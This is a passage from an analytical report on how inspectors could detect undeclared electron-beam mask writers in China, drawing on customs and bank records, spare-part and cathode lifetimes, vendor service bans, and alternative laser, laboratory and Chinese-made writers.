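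The size of this gap is hard to judge. Guanshi cites a SEMI estimate that in-house shops account for about 65 percent of the world market for chip masks. It also cites Chinese industry figures that domestic firms supply about 10 percent of China's chip masks and 3 percent of the advanced ones. If SMIC makes most of its own advanced masks, 3 percent seems too low to cover all the advanced masks China uses, so the figure probably counts only those that chipmakers buy from outside suppliers. An inspector who used it to estimate how many advanced masks China can make would get a number that is far too low.

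Staff biographies can reveal that a mask shop exists. Guanshi describes the careers of its senior mask engineers to show that they are qualified. Two of them helped build mask shops at SMIC and at SiEn, another Chinese chipmaker, before they joined Guanshi. SiEn therefore has or had its own mask shop, although Guanshi's list of mask makers omits it. Former employees may also know which writers a shop had when they left.

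There is even less evidence about the plants linked to Huawei. Patel and colleagues estimate that these plants spent $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024. One mask writer at 130 million yuan (about $18 million) would be about 0.25% of that, so the total could include one without anyone noticing. The plants could also get their masks from SMIC or an independent shop. Guanshi's main customer could be almost any Chinese chipmaker, and nothing in the reply connects that customer to Huawei or rules Huawei out.

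### Customs records, tenders and permits

A mask shop needs official approval before it is built. Guanshi registered its project with the authorities and obtained environmental and energy approvals. Such documents could lead an inspector to a shop that has published nothing else, but they are much less useful for counting writers. For example, Guanshi later raised its planned spending from 1.61 billion to 1.93 billion yuan under its existing approvals, partly to buy more writers and inspection machines. An in-house shop could be harder to spot, because it may be inside a chip plant whose permits already cover similar chemicals and clean rooms.

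Public tenders are unlikely to add much, because so few companies make mask writers. Guanshi describes a private process in which the supplier examines the buyer's shareholders, staff, finances and technical ability before quoting a price and negotiating a contract. The budget for Qingyi's new chip-mask plant has only one item for tenders, a 100,000-yuan agent's fee listed with land and design costs. Qingyi based its equipment budget on past purchases and market quotations.

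Customs declarations are more promising, since every imported writer should have one. Inspectors would need the individual declarations, because published trade statistics use an international tariff code that combines mask writers with mask-repair machines and several other kinds of equipment. They would also have to check the declarations against company accounts.

Comparing customs records with company accounts can mislead, as Guanshi's display business shows. In 2022 Guanshi declared exports of 219 million yuan to customs but reported export sales of only 21 million in its accounts. Most of the difference was innocent. Guanshi had processed screens that belonged to foreign customers, so customs recorded the screens' full value and Guanshi recorded only its fee. Replacements for returned goods had also crossed the border without a sale. A mask writer could likewise enter China on lease,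 on loan or in the name of a trading company, and the shop that used it might never record a purchase.

Bank records could help resolve such cases. Guanshi pays for imported machines with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the agreed documents arrive. It had 155 million yuan of these outstanding in September 2025, three months before the 28-nanometre writer was delivered. The bank's file would normally name the seller and describe the goods, but inspectors could see it only if the agreement or the Chinese government gave them access.

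A machine's book value is a poor guide to whether it is still in use. Guanshi plans to depreciate its equipment over ten years to 5 percent of its original cost. Mask writers often last longer than that, so a fully depreciated writer may still be making masks.

The best records are probably outside China. According to Guanshi, a supplier vets a buyer, then sends the buyer's details to its own government for review, and quotes a price only if the government approves. If suppliers treat all Chinese buyers this way, the exporting governments should have a file on each writer sold since the reviews began, including those that went to SMIC and other in-house shops. The files would not cover older sales, machines resold within China or writers made there. But they should include refused applications, from which inspectors could learn who had tried to get a writer.

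## Maintenance, spare parts and the withdrawal of vendor service

Orders for parts and repairs are more recent evidence that a mask writer still works than the export record of its sale, which may be ten years old. The machine has to place lines to within a few nanometres, and some of its parts wear out or drift, so most owners keep ordering parts and repairs from the manufacturer. Inspectors could use those orders to look for undeclared machines. Governments could also block the orders to put machines out of action, but inspectors would then lose that evidence.

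### What owners have to replace or adjust

| Part | What goes wrong | Who can supply it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron source | The crystal evaporates | The writer's maker, perhaps independent cathode makers | Every few months to a year |
| Blanking plate (multi-beam only) | Its electronics degrade | IMS or NuFlare, each for its own machines | Every one to several years |
| Deflection amplifiers | Voltages drift, circuits fail | The writer's maker | On failure |
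| Stage | Moving parts wear | NuFlare for its own machines, JEOL for its own and IMS's | Regular upkeep |
| Vacuum pumps | Seals and bearings wear | Many industrial suppliers | Regular overhaul |
| Calibration | The beam drifts | The machine itself, or the maker's engineers after a repair | Between masks or during one |
| Software | Bugs, new data formats | The writer's maker | Occasional updates |

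The intervals for the electron source and the blanking plate come from manufacturers' figures. The others are what one would expect of such equipment.

A deflection amplifier converts a digital position into the voltage that steers the beam to that position. NuFlare gave the EBM-8000 faster amplifiers to shorten the pause after each move, and extra temperature control to reduce drift, according to an abstract published by the optics society SPIE. An owner who lost access to NuFlare's amplifiers might build slower ones. If the pause on a VSB writer doubled from 50 to 100 nanoseconds, a mask with 300 billion flashes would take about four hours longer. A secret plant could tolerate that delay, though a commercial mask shop would dislike it. Noisy amplifiers would do more harm because they would misplace flashes.

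Stages are harder to improvise because a laser system has to track the stage's position as it moves inside the vacuum, and any tracking error becomes an error in the pattern. NuFlare said in 2023 that it wanted to make its stage easier to maintain, so the current one probably needs regular maintenance.

Vacuum pumps are the easiest parts to obtain elsewhere. McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who worked on export controls, told a US House subcommittee that chipmaking machines can often take competing components from several suppliers (*Protecting the Foundation*, 2025).

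Routine calibration doesn't require a visit from the vendor. NuFlare's machines can measure the beam's current after finishing one mask and before starting the next, or between strips of the same mask, by using the stage to move a small metal collector under the beam. Software updates matter most to shops whose patterns keep changing. A plant that printed one design for years could keep using its existing version.

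Most commercial owners nevertheless pay for outside help. JEOL's *Service Level Agreements*, which cover the company's instruments in general, offer maintenance visits, repairs, consumables, telephone support, help with software bugs and a discount on moving a machine. An owner who used the discount to move a mask writer would reveal its new location to JEOL.

Makers sell so few mask writers that their engineers could know each machine. Sangyo Times, a Japanese trade publisher, estimated the whole market at four or five electron-beam writers a year in 2008 and 2009, and eight or nine in 2010.

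### How long cathodes last

The electron source is a hot crystal called a cathode. The one in JEOL's *JBX-3050MV Electron Beam Lithography System*, a VSB writer, is a single crystal of lanthanum hexaboride. Heat gives some of the electrons in the crystal enough energy to escape, in proportion to

T² · e^(−W / kT)

where T is the temperature in kelvin, W is the energy an electron needs to escape (the work function) and k is Boltzmann's constant. For lanthanum hexaboride, W is about 2.7 electronvolts, so heating the crystal from 1,800 to 1,810 kelvin releases about 11 percent more electrons.

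A hotter cathode crystal also evaporates faster. NuFlare told Sangyo Times in about 2011 that it had to balance brightness against cathode life. Its engineers face the same choice in multi-beam machines. Suzuki and Miyamoto write in *Current and future usage of the electron source* that the owner has to shut the writer down to replace the cathode.

A NuFlare patent application, *Method for Estimating Cathode Lifetime of Electron Gun* (2023), describes how a mask writer can keep its beam steady as the cathode's crystal shrinks. The control system starts the cathode at roughly the lowest temperature that gives enough current. As the crystal evaporates, the system adjusts a voltage in the electron gun to hold the current at the mask constant. It also raises the temperature about every two weeks, for example by 10 °C. Each rise helps less than the last, and the cathode is finished when a further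 rise has no effect. The system estimates when this will happen and displays a warning about two weeks before.

The number of months this takes on a VSB writer is harder to estimate. General-use lanthanum hexaboride cathodes typically last at least 1,000 hours (about six weeks of continuous running), and cerium hexaboride ones at least 1,500 hours (about nine weeks), according to Electron Microscopy Sciences' *Lanthanum and cerium hexaboride LaB6 and CeB6 cathodes*.

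Mask-writer cathodes probably last longer. NuFlare Technology's *Electron beam writing apparatus and cathode life span prediction method*, a patent for a VSB machine, describes predicting cathode failure from several months of readings, which would be pointless if cathodes failed sooner. NuFlare reported in 2023 that the source in its multi-beam machines lasted a year. Six months is a reasonable guess for a VSB writer, but three months or a year would also fit the evidence.

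The EBM-8000 has a turret that swaps cathodes without letting air into the electron gun. *Turret-type electron gun for EBM-8000* (Miyamoto, Kendall and Saito, 2013) reports that this cuts the downtime for replacing a cathode by 80 percent. A secret owner could do much of this work without an engineer from NuFlare, as long as the turret still held fresh cathodes.

Cathode sales would be a poor way to find a hidden VSB writer. If each cathode lasts six months, about 200 machines would use about 400 a year, and a hidden machine would add only two. Its owner could run it for five years on ten spares.

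Other companies might also supply cathodes. Hitachi High-Tech's *Electron Source* page lists lithography among the uses of cathodes from Applied Physics Technologies, which mainly serves makers of inspection equipment and metal 3D printers. But a general-purpose cathode might not be stable enough for a mask writer, because the EBM-8000's beam current must not fluctuate by more than 0.1 percent. NuFlare has also worked on its own cathodes. Its patent *High-brightness lanthanum hexaboride cathode and method for manufacturing of cathode* describes a crystal cut at a different angle, which can supply a high current at a lower temperature and so lasts longer.

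The temperature record is probably more useful to an inspector than the sales figures. If a shop said its writer had been off for six months, but the cathode was 100 degrees hotter than at the last visit, the inspector would have reason to doubt the claim. The record would not show whether the machine had been writing or standing by with its cathode hot, and an owner with access to the control computer might alter it. The inspector could compare the record with the crystal's wear and the dates of cathode deliveries.

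### How long blanking plates last

IMS reported in 2024 that the aperture and blanking assemblies in its multi-beam writers lasted more than 2.5 years on average, and that some had run for over 5.5 years without trouble. It put the lifetime of NuFlare's assemblies at about one year.

IMS was comparing its own product with a rival's, and the two figures do not measure the same thing. NuFlare reported in 2023, in the account IMS relied on, that the plates had worked stably at customers' sites for about a year. The first of these machines went on sale only in 2021, so the year may be how long NuFlare had been able to observe the plates rather than how long they take to fail.

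There is still a physical reason to expect NuFlare's plates to wear out sooner. Fast electrons produce X-rays when they hit the plates, and the X-rays knock electrons loose in the thin insulating layers of the plates' transistors, leaving positive charge trapped there. As the charge builds up, the transistors switch at the wrong voltage or leak current, until some beams no longer turn on and off properly.

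The X-rays can't have more energy than the electrons that produce them. In IMS's machines the electrons reach the plate at 5,000 electronvolts, and a twentieth of a millimetre of silicon stops most of the resulting X-rays. NuFlare's electrons arrive at 50,000 electronvolts and produce X-rays that can pass through several millimetres. NuFlare acknowledges that its plates need special protection against radiation.

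The one-year figure may already be out of date. *Recent advancement and future plans on electron multi-beam mask writers* (Yasuda, Motosugi and colleagues, 2024) reports that NuFlare's MBM-3000 has a redesigned plate with twice as many beams. The extra circuits could cause more failures, or NuFlare could have reduced failures by improving the shielding. An inspector would need each model's replacement dates from the company's service records.

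### Looking for a hidden writer in plate orders

If every machine runs continuously and owners replace only worn plates, the expected number of orders is

plates per year = number of machines / average life in years

If there are 60 IMS machines and each machine's plate lasts 2.5 years, the owners need 24 plates a year. One hidden machine would add 0.4 plates a year, or two in five years.

Nobody would notice the extra orders in the total. If plates failed at random, the number of orders would typically vary by about five a year, and inspectors would have to add up 600 years of orders before the extra ones exceeded twice the normal variation. Plates wear out, so they probably fail more regularly than that. If their lives varied by about 30 percent around the average, the wait would fall to 54 years, but inspectors would still have to know the average life exactly. A fleet of 60 machines whose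 plates lasted 15 days less than expected would order as many as 61 machines with normal plates. IMS has probably delivered 75 to 100 machines, so the hidden writer's share of the orders would be even smaller.

Inspectors would see much more if they knew where each plate went. The table uses the same 2.5-year life and assumes that a declared shop orders the plates for the hidden writer.

| What inspectors know | What one hidden writer changes |
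|---|---|
| Total orders from 60 declared writers | 24.4 plates a year instead of 24 |
| Orders from a shop with ten declared writers | 4.4 a year instead of 4 |
| Orders from a shop with one declared writer | 0.8 a year instead of 0.4 |
| The serial number and whereabouts of every plate | A particular plate is missing |

For the last method to work, IMS would have to give each plate a number, record which machine it went into, and send a replacement only in exchange for the old plate. Suppose a shop has a declared writer with plate 57 and a hidden writer with worn plate 12, which IMS has listed as lost. The shop says that plate 57 has failed and asks for a new one. If it returns plate 57, it has only one good plate for two machines. If it returns plate 12 instead, IMS can see that the number doesn't match.

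The shop might try to change the number. IMS could guard against this by testing each plate before delivery and recording which beams were slightly weak or faulty, since that pattern would be hard to copy. It could also check whether the wear on a returned plate matched the hours the declared machine had run.

The records would need to go back to the first machines. Judging by its deliveries since 2016, IMS has probably supplied roughly 250 plates, which is few enough to trace individually. But some owners may have thrown old plates away, and inspectors could not tell a discarded plate from one in a hidden machine. The maker would also have to take back the plate in any retired writer, because another machine might use it.

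Even a perfect record of new plates might reveal a hidden writer too late, because the writer would start with a plate already installed. If that plate lasted 2.5 years, a writer that makes seven mask sets a year could finish 17 before needing a new one, and a secret AI chip plant might need only one set. A writer that made only replacement masks for one design would be busy about a seventh of the time, so if wear depends on use, its plate might last 17 years.

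### Stockpiled parts

A secret owner could also buy spares before an agreement took effect. Two extra blanking plates would keep a continuously running machine working for another five years, and the purchase would go unnoticed among 24 ordinary orders. The beam causes the radiation damage, so an unused plate should keep well in storage.

Honest owners have reasons to keep spares too. If each of the 60 declared writers had one plate in reserve, the owners would hold 2.5 years' supply, and a rush of orders could mean only that they were worried about deliveries. Inspectors could ask to see the spares and check their numbers. Without these checks, they would not know whether a plate was in storage or in a hidden machine.

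Chinese chipmakers have already responded to the prospect of restrictions by buying far more scanners. McGuire reports that they bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. He describes the surge as stockpiling, although some of the purchases were for ordinary expansion. Spare parts are cheaper and easier to store than scanners, so a threat to cut off service would probably lead to at least as large a rush to buy parts.

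VSB writers have no blanking plate, so inspectors could not detect a hidden VSB writer from plate orders. They would have to rely more on repair visits, machine records and sales of larger parts such as amplifiers and stages.

### What happened when American engineers stopped servicing Chinese plants

In October 2022 the United States restricted its citizens and companies from servicing equipment at advanced chip plants in China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules covered components and expertise as well as whole machines. According to McGuire, all US companies then stopped visiting those plants and supporting them remotely.

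The plants kept working. McGuire's main example is SMIC South, which he describes as China's most advanced plant and the site of its largest 7-nanometre production line. Three years after the rule, it had expanded its capacity and improved its yields. But McGuire says that China still could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. He attributes this to export controls as a whole, so it is impossible to tell how much the loss of service contributed.

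McGuire thinks SMIC South coped because companies from allied countries kept helping. Engineers from those countries remained at SMIC's and Huawei's plants, and suppliers could still ship them many machines. He cites a congressional investigation, which found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese customers barred to American firms more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. The two companies' total revenue from China grew by only half.

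This explains how the Dutch and Japanese machines stayed in good order, but it is a weaker explanation for the American ones. An ASML engineer can repair a scanner but would not normally have the parts or software for an American etching machine. SMIC's staff must have either found other ways to keep the American machines running or replaced some of them. They may have used stored parts, independent repairers or supplies that passed through other companies. Until December 2024, a loophole in US rules also let foreign subsidiaries of American companies sell some equipment to certain restricted plants.

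McGuire wants tighter controls, so he has a reason to emphasise the help from allies. Still, the case shows that cutting off one country's engineers does not necessarily stop a plant, even after three years. The case is a poor test of what would happen if every supplier left at once.

The same US rule would have had little direct effect on mask writers, because none of the main suppliers is American. If only the United States ordered its companies to stop servicing a Chinese mask shop, NuFlare, JEOL and IMS could continue unless their own governments intervened or the rule covered American parts or people involved in the servicing. The US government would have the most influence over IMS, which Intel controls.

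### Dutch controls and the 2026 proposals

The Netherlands and Japan joined the US controls in early 2023, but mainly by restricting sales. CSIS concluded that their understanding with the US most likely covered advanced lithography machines, including the electron-beam tools that write masks. It thought the governments might also have restricted technical advice, but called this speculative. In November 2025 McGuire said the allies still largely did not restrict the servicing of controlled machines or of equipment at advanced Chinese plants.

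The Dutch government has some room to go further. CSIS explains that EU law lets a member state require licences for goods outside the common list if they might contribute to nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. The cabinet could then act without a vote in parliament. CSIS also cites a 2021 recommendation by an American commission on AI that the three governments normally refuse to license advanced lithography equipment for China, partly to limit Chinese firms' ability to repair or replace the equipment they already had.

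ASML's immersion scanners would be a good test of complete service withdrawal, because they need maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site at Chinese plants. In the American Enterprise Institute report *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue that without a service ban, China could keep its existing scanners running indefinitely, even if it could buy no more. McGuire goes further, saying China probably couldn't operate them without ASML.

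Both proposals would start with diplomacy or an exemption for allies that adopt the same rules, but they would cover different machines. Fedasiuk and Torres would end service for scanners above a technical threshold, whoever owned them, so that a chipmaker could not avoid the ban by using an unlisted company.

McGuire would instead target particular plants. US rules already forbid anyone to service an item they know was exported illegally. He proposes that the Commerce Department presume that equipment at any advanced plant on its list was exported illegally, or that the plant makes chips illegally. Foreign engineers would then need an American licence to work there. His rule would cover all chipmaking equipment in the plant, presumably including the mask writers in an in-house mask shop on the same site.

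The MATCH Act would give allied governments time to adopt similar controls before Washington imposed its own bans on sales and service. The service ban would cover repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026). In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk for ASML at up to $9 billion.

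IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. The government's objections concerned sovereignty and the cost to ASML. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December. The outlet is Chinese state media and has an interest in highlighting disagreements between Washington and its allies, but Faisal reports similar criticism from Jetten. The MATCH Act was still a proposal on 4 December, so its effect on production remains a prediction.

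### How soon a mask writer would stop

A service ban would probably work more slowly on mask writers than on scanners. With no spares, a NuFlare multi-beam writer might stop after about a year, when its cathode or blanking plate wore out. The blanking plate in an IMS writer might last two or three years, or more than five with luck, although the cathode could fail first. A VSB writer would need a new cathode within months, but its owner could store plenty of them and might find another supplier. Any of these machines could break down much earlier if an amplifier, a power supply or the stage failed.

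Most of these periods are longer than the two months or so one writer would need to make a full mask set. A government that wants a service ban to stop secret chip production should therefore start with scanners, which a plant needs for as long as it makes chips.

A ban on servicing mask writers would do more damage to a commercial mask shop than to a small secret programme. A commercial shop constantly produces new designs to tight tolerances and delivery dates, and its customers might leave as soon as its writers became unreliable, well before the machines stopped. A government could use the threat of a ban to bargain with a country that depended on the shop, even if the ban would do little to a secret programme.

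### Servicing machines or shutting them down

When a manufacturer stops servicing a mask writer, it also stops learning where the machine is, whether it works and which parts it has used. In 2022, American companies ended their visits and remote support at the plants in China that most concerned the US government, and so lost their routine view of their machines there. ASML's engineers stayed and could still see the scanners at those plants.

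The loss of information from vendor service may outlast the ban. Owners who cannot call the manufacturer will train their own staff, buy parts from dealers and take components out of old machines. They may also pay local companies to make replacements. If the manufacturer later resumed service, its records would have a gap, the machines might have changed, and some owners might no longer need its help.

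Advocates of a service ban can reply that information about a machine does not stop it from making chips. McGuire expects China's advanced production to decline without foreign service and to continue for the foreseeable future with it. If he is right about scanners, and the aim is to reduce China's output, losing information about some machines may be acceptable. This argument is weaker for mask writers, because even an unsupported writer could make several mask sets before it failed.

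Inspectors would not automatically learn what service engineers see. NuFlare's contracts protect its customers' secrets, and a Chinese mask shop would have good reason to turn NuFlare's engineers away if it thought they were reporting to a foreign government. An AI agreement would therefore have to permit the reporting openly.

Governments could avoid part of the conflict by withholding service only from owners who refuse to declare a machine or let inspectors see it. Other owners would still receive new parts in exchange for old ones, which would give them a practical reason to keep their writers on the list. The threat would be weak against an owner with a full store of spares, but it would grow stronger as those spares ran out, provided that NuFlare, JEOL and IMS all applied the same rule and no other company could supply the parts.

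## Mask writers from other makers

An inspector who asked only NuFlare, JEOL and IMS for delivery records would miss electron-beam and laser machines from about ten other makers. Most of these machines could not write the finest masks for a 7-nanometre chip. But the German company Vistec sells an electron-beam mask writer, and several Chinese groups are developing their own.

### What the finest masks require

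Drawing fine enough lines is easier than meeting the other requirements for a mask writer. An immersion scanner uses 193-nanometre light and has a numerical aperture of 1.35, so even with k₁ at its theoretical minimum of 0.25, it can't print a dense pattern with lines narrower than about 36 nanometres in one exposure. The pattern on the mask is four times larger, so its main lines are at least 143 nanometres wide. Assist features are narrower, but most electron-beam machines could draw them too.

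Putting the lines in the right place is harder. *Evaluation of a next generation EB mask writer for hp 32nm lithography* (Komagata, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2010) cites an industry roadmap for chips with a half pitch of 32 nanometres. The roadmap allowed placement errors of 3.8 nanometres on the mask, or 2.7 if chipmakers split the layer over two exposures. A 7-nanometre process without EUV also splits its finest layers and presumably tolerates less error, so 2.7 nanometres is a generous limit for it.

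Speed matters less, because a secret plant could wait a long time for each mask. *Technological Evolution and Future Development Trends of Electron Beam Lithography* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that a VSB writer might need more than 30 hours for a complex 7-nanometre mask. A plant that wrote its 34 finest masks in a year, on one machine running 70 percent of the time, could spend about a week writing each one.

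### Laboratory machines

Most electron-beam machines in universities fill in the pattern spot by spot with a fine round beam. Raith in Germany and Elionix in Japan sell them. JEOL sells both these research machines and mask writers, so an inspector would have to ask about the two separately. The research machines can draw very fine lines. Guo and colleagues describe a 200-kilovolt JEOL machine at the University of Southampton that makes patterns smaller than 5 nanometres.

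These machines are slow because they expose so many spots. Leaving out stage movement and calibration,

write time = A × c × max(D / I, 1 / (f × p²))

where A is the area of the pattern, c is the share of it that needs exposing, D is the dose, I is the beam current, f is the number of spots the machine can expose per second and p is the distance between spots. The beam has to deliver the dose and the electronics have to step through the spots, so the slower of the two sets the pace.

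Most of the numbers in this estimate come from a purchase specification that Tsinghua University published for a 100-kilovolt machine. It requires more than 1 nanoampere in a beam 3 nanometres wide, and at least 100 million spots per second. If the machine exposes half of an area of 104 by 130 millimetres, with a resist that needs 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre, one mask takes 16 days at 1 nanoampere, or about two days at 10 nanoamperes with spots 20 nanometres apart. Both times are probably too short, because resists usually need a higher dose at 100 kilovolts than at the 50 kilovolts of a mask writer.

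The wider beam would still be fine enough for 143-nanometre lines, and an owner could use it to write all 34 masks in three or four months, so speed alone doesn't rule out a laboratory machine.

Placement is the more serious obstacle. The machine can steer its beam over only a small square, called a field, before the stage has to move. With fields half a millimetre wide, a mask would have about 54,000 of them. Tsinghua's specification allows errors of up to 15 nanometres in either direction, both where neighbouring fields meet and when the machine aligns one layer with another. This is more than five times the 2.7-nanometre limit, although the two figures measure slightly different things. A 15-nanometre error on the mask shrinks to almost 4 nanometres on the wafer, which would probably still ruin many 7-nanometre chips.

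The specification is the worst performance that Tsinghua would accept, and a good machine might do better. An owner could also write every mask on the same machine. Errors that repeated from mask to mask would then shift all the layers together and do little harm, but random errors would remain.

Some laboratory machines can't hold a mask. Tsinghua asks for room for samples at least 5 millimetres thick, but a standard six-inch mask is 6.35 millimetres thick, so it wouldn't fit in a machine that only just met the specification. One Raith model draws 8-nanometre lines but takes samples no larger than two inches.

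Other universities offer mask making. Peking University lists high-resolution photomasks among the uses of its 125-kilovolt machine, which it rents to outsiders for 2,500 yuan an hour. The machine is open for 800 hours a year, which is enough time for two masks at 16 days each. Each mask would cost nearly a million yuan.

### Vistec's shaped-beam machines

Vistec, based in Jena, makes VSB machines, which expose a whole rectangle in each flash, like NuFlare's. They can also expose a small repeated figure in a single flash, a technique called cell projection. Vistec (2026) describes its SB255 as suitable for both writing directly on wafers and making masks.

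Vistec's customers are spread more widely than those of the big three. The University of Tokyo recently installed an SB255. The Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute has one Vistec machine for 200-millimetre wafers and is installing another for 300-millimetre wafers. Vistec also reports a "double-digit number" of installations at foundries that make chips from compound semiconductors, such as gallium arsenide, instead of silicon. An inspector who visited only mask shops would find few of these machines.

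It is unclear whether an SB255 could write the finest masks for a 7-nanometre chip. Vistec's announcement does not give the machine's placement accuracy or how long it takes to write a mask, and it mentions mask writing for compound semiconductors, optics and quantum devices rather than for advanced processors. Still, the machine has the shaped beam that makes VSB writers fast, and Vistec sells it for masks. A register should include it unless tests show that it places lines too inaccurately.

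Registering Vistec's machines should be feasible. The company has service centres in Asia, Europe and the United States, and a Taiwanese subsidiary that employs field engineers, so it should have records much like NuFlare's.

### Laser writers

Laser writers are fast, but their lines are too coarse for the finest masks. Heidelberg Instruments (2024) says its ULTRA mask writer can draw features as small as 500 nanometres and cover up to 580 square millimetres a minute. At that speed it could write a 104 by 130 millimetre area in 23 minutes. Its smallest features would be 125 nanometres wide on the chip.

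CFMEE, a company in Hefei, makes the LDW series of mask writers, which draws lines finer than 350 nanometres and can write masks for chips of the 130- to 90-nanometre generations. An LDW costs 7–12 million yuan, around a tenth of the likely price of Guanshi's 28-nanometre writer. CFMEE has also completed a state-backed project to develop a machine for 90- to 65-nanometre masks.

Mycronic's machines do similar work for commercial mask shops. Tekscend Photomask (2025) installed a Mycronic SLX1 at its plant in Corbeil, France, partly to replace end-of-life machines. Tekscend does not state the smallest feature size the SLX1 can write.

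A secret plant could use a laser writer for up to 42 of the 76 masks in a set and its electron-beam writer for the other 34. This would save time, but the plant would still need the electron-beam writer. Inspectors would therefore lose little by leaving lasers off the register, and they would avoid a lot of work. Heidelberg Instruments alone has installed more than 1,400 systems in over 50 countries, though that total includes desktop machines and others that nobody would use for chip masks.

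A new Chinese laser system might change this. According to MRJ-Laserclean (2025), a website that sells laser equipment, a research team has built a system that writes features close to 30 nanometres wide and covers 42.7 square millimetres a minute. At that rate a mask would take a little over five hours, less than most VSB writers need. But the report is second-hand and gives no placement accuracy, and the system may not reach its top speed and finest detail at the same time. A scientist quoted in the report expects the system to be used first for small batches of specialised products. Inspectors should watch for a test on chip masks before treating it as a rival to electron beams.

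### Writing on wafers without masks

A secret plant could in principle avoid masks by drawing each layer directly on the wafer with electrons. The American company Multibeam sells machines that do this with many electron-beam columns side by side. Multibeam (2026) announced that National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan had ordered its new MBX model, with shipment planned for 2027. The university will use it mainly to develop ways of connecting several chips in one package.

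Such machines are far too slow to replace scanners. IMS's first production mask writer has a total beam current of up to 1 microampere, according to Guo and colleagues. At that current, exposing half the area of a 300-millimetre wafer, with a resist that needs 20 microcoulombs per square centimetre, would take about two hours per layer. ASML's NXT:2100i scanner can expose 295 wafers an hour.

Drawing just the 34 finest layers this way would take 68 hours per wafer. A machine that ran 70 percent of the time would finish about 90 wafers a year. With 12 working AI chips per wafer, as in the earlier example of a secret plant, it would produce roughly 1,100 chips a year. One scanner could print 24,000 chips a month. To match a plant processing 10,000 wafers a month, a government would need about 1,300 of these machines.

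Guo and colleagues mention a proposed design with about a million beams that could handle 100 wafers an hour. With the same resist and pattern, it would need around 200 times the current of the IMS machine. They explain that this is difficult because electrons repel one another, so a stronger current blurs the beams.

A government that wanted only a few thousand chips could conceivably evade a mask register by writing patterns directly onto wafers. This would be expensive, because the machines would also have to align each layer with the last to within a few nanometres. A machine built for wafers might also be able to write masks if its stage can hold the plate, so inspectors should not exempt it just because its maker advertises it for wafers.

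### Electron-beam machines made in China

Chinese groups have built laboratory machines and put some on sale, but there is no public evidence that any of these groups has delivered an electron-beam mask writer to a mask shop.

The best-known machine is Xizhi, from Zhejiang University. Chen's *EBL system marks leap in quantum technology* (2025) reported in August that the 100-kilovolt machine had entered application testing and was commercially available. EHangzhou's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) says it is meant for quantum chips and semiconductor research and draws directly on the chip without a mask.

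The market-research firm TrendForce gives Xizhi's line width as 8 nanometres and its precision as 0.6 nanometres, and says research institutions were discussing purchases. That precision seems good enough for any mask if it holds across a whole plate, but the figure may describe only how finely the machine can position its beam within one field. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* points out that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput as well as precision. Zuhair's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML’s High‑NA EUV* says Xizhi takes hours on a single output.

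Other Chinese machines are already in use, though no one has reported using them for advanced masks. Guo and colleagues name the Pharos 310, made by Beijing Jinjing Technology, which draws features smaller than 15 nanometres and has several users. They also list the Institute of Electrical Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the 48th Research Institute of the state-owned electronics group CETC, the Shenzhen company Kunteng and their own institute, the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy. They consider some Chinese products close to comparable foreign ones, but say commercial machines still lag behind research results.

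Guo and colleagues identify three main areas of weakness: stable high-voltage electron sources, accurate electron columns, and the fast electronics that generate the pattern and steer the beam. The electronics would be harder to build for a VSB writer, because they have to divide the design into rectangles in real time and keep the current even as the beam changes shape. A multi-beam writer would also need a blanking plate, and Guo and colleagues say that few of these are usable once made. A group that has built a good laboratory machine therefore still has more development work to do before it can build a mask writer.

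There are signs that some Chinese groups want to build mask writers. A post in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on an online defence forum, reproduces the summary of a conference talk by CETC's 48th institute about Chinese electron-beam machines and their uses, including photomasks. Another member, tokenanalyst, interprets a Chinese patent on focusing many electron beams as a design for a multi-beam mask writer. A talk and a patent can show what engineers are working on, but neither is evidence of a working machine.

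The mask shops' purchases suggest that Chinese writers were not yet a practical choice in 2026. Guanshi and Longtu still relied mostly on imports, and Guanshi would have had good reason to tell the stock exchange about a Chinese alternative.

We learn less from this about SMIC and the plants linked to Huawei, which are the most likely first users of a Chinese mask writer. Guo and colleagues say several organisations are working on electron-beam technology without publicising it. A mask writer could remain hidden as easily as the maker of China's immersion scanners did.

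A subsidy application might reveal a first sale. Beijing pays up to 30 percent of the contract price for the first examples of major new equipment, according to Guo and colleagues, and its files would presumably name the buyer. Imported parts are a weaker lead because, although most vacuum pumps in these machines come from Germany or Japan, laboratories buy the same kinds for many other purposes.

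### Where to draw the technical line

The table sorts the main alternatives by how well they could write the finest masks for a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV. The mask times are estimates from the figures above.

| Machine | Finest lines | Time for one mask | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistec SB255 | – | – | Accuracy unclear |
| 100-kilovolt laboratory machine | 10 nm or finer | 2 to 16 days | Placement |
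| Xizhi | 8 nm | Probably days | Speed, and perhaps placement |
| Chinese multi-channel laser | About 30 nm | About 5 hours | No sign of use on chip masks |
| CFMEE LDW laser | Under 350 nm | – | Lines too coarse |
| Heidelberg ULTRA laser | 500 nm | 23 minutes | Lines too coarse |

Line width would be a bad basis for deciding which machines to register. A limit of 20 nanometres, for example, would include many university machines that place their lines too inaccurately for advanced masks. Beam voltage would be worse, because a limit of 100 kilovolts would include Peking University's machine but miss NuFlare's EBM-9000. Nakayamada, Kamikubo and colleagues report that the EBM-9000 accelerates its electrons to 50 kilovolts.

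Speed is more useful, but several slow machines can share a job. Five laboratory machines that each took 16 days per mask could write the 34 finest masks in about five months.

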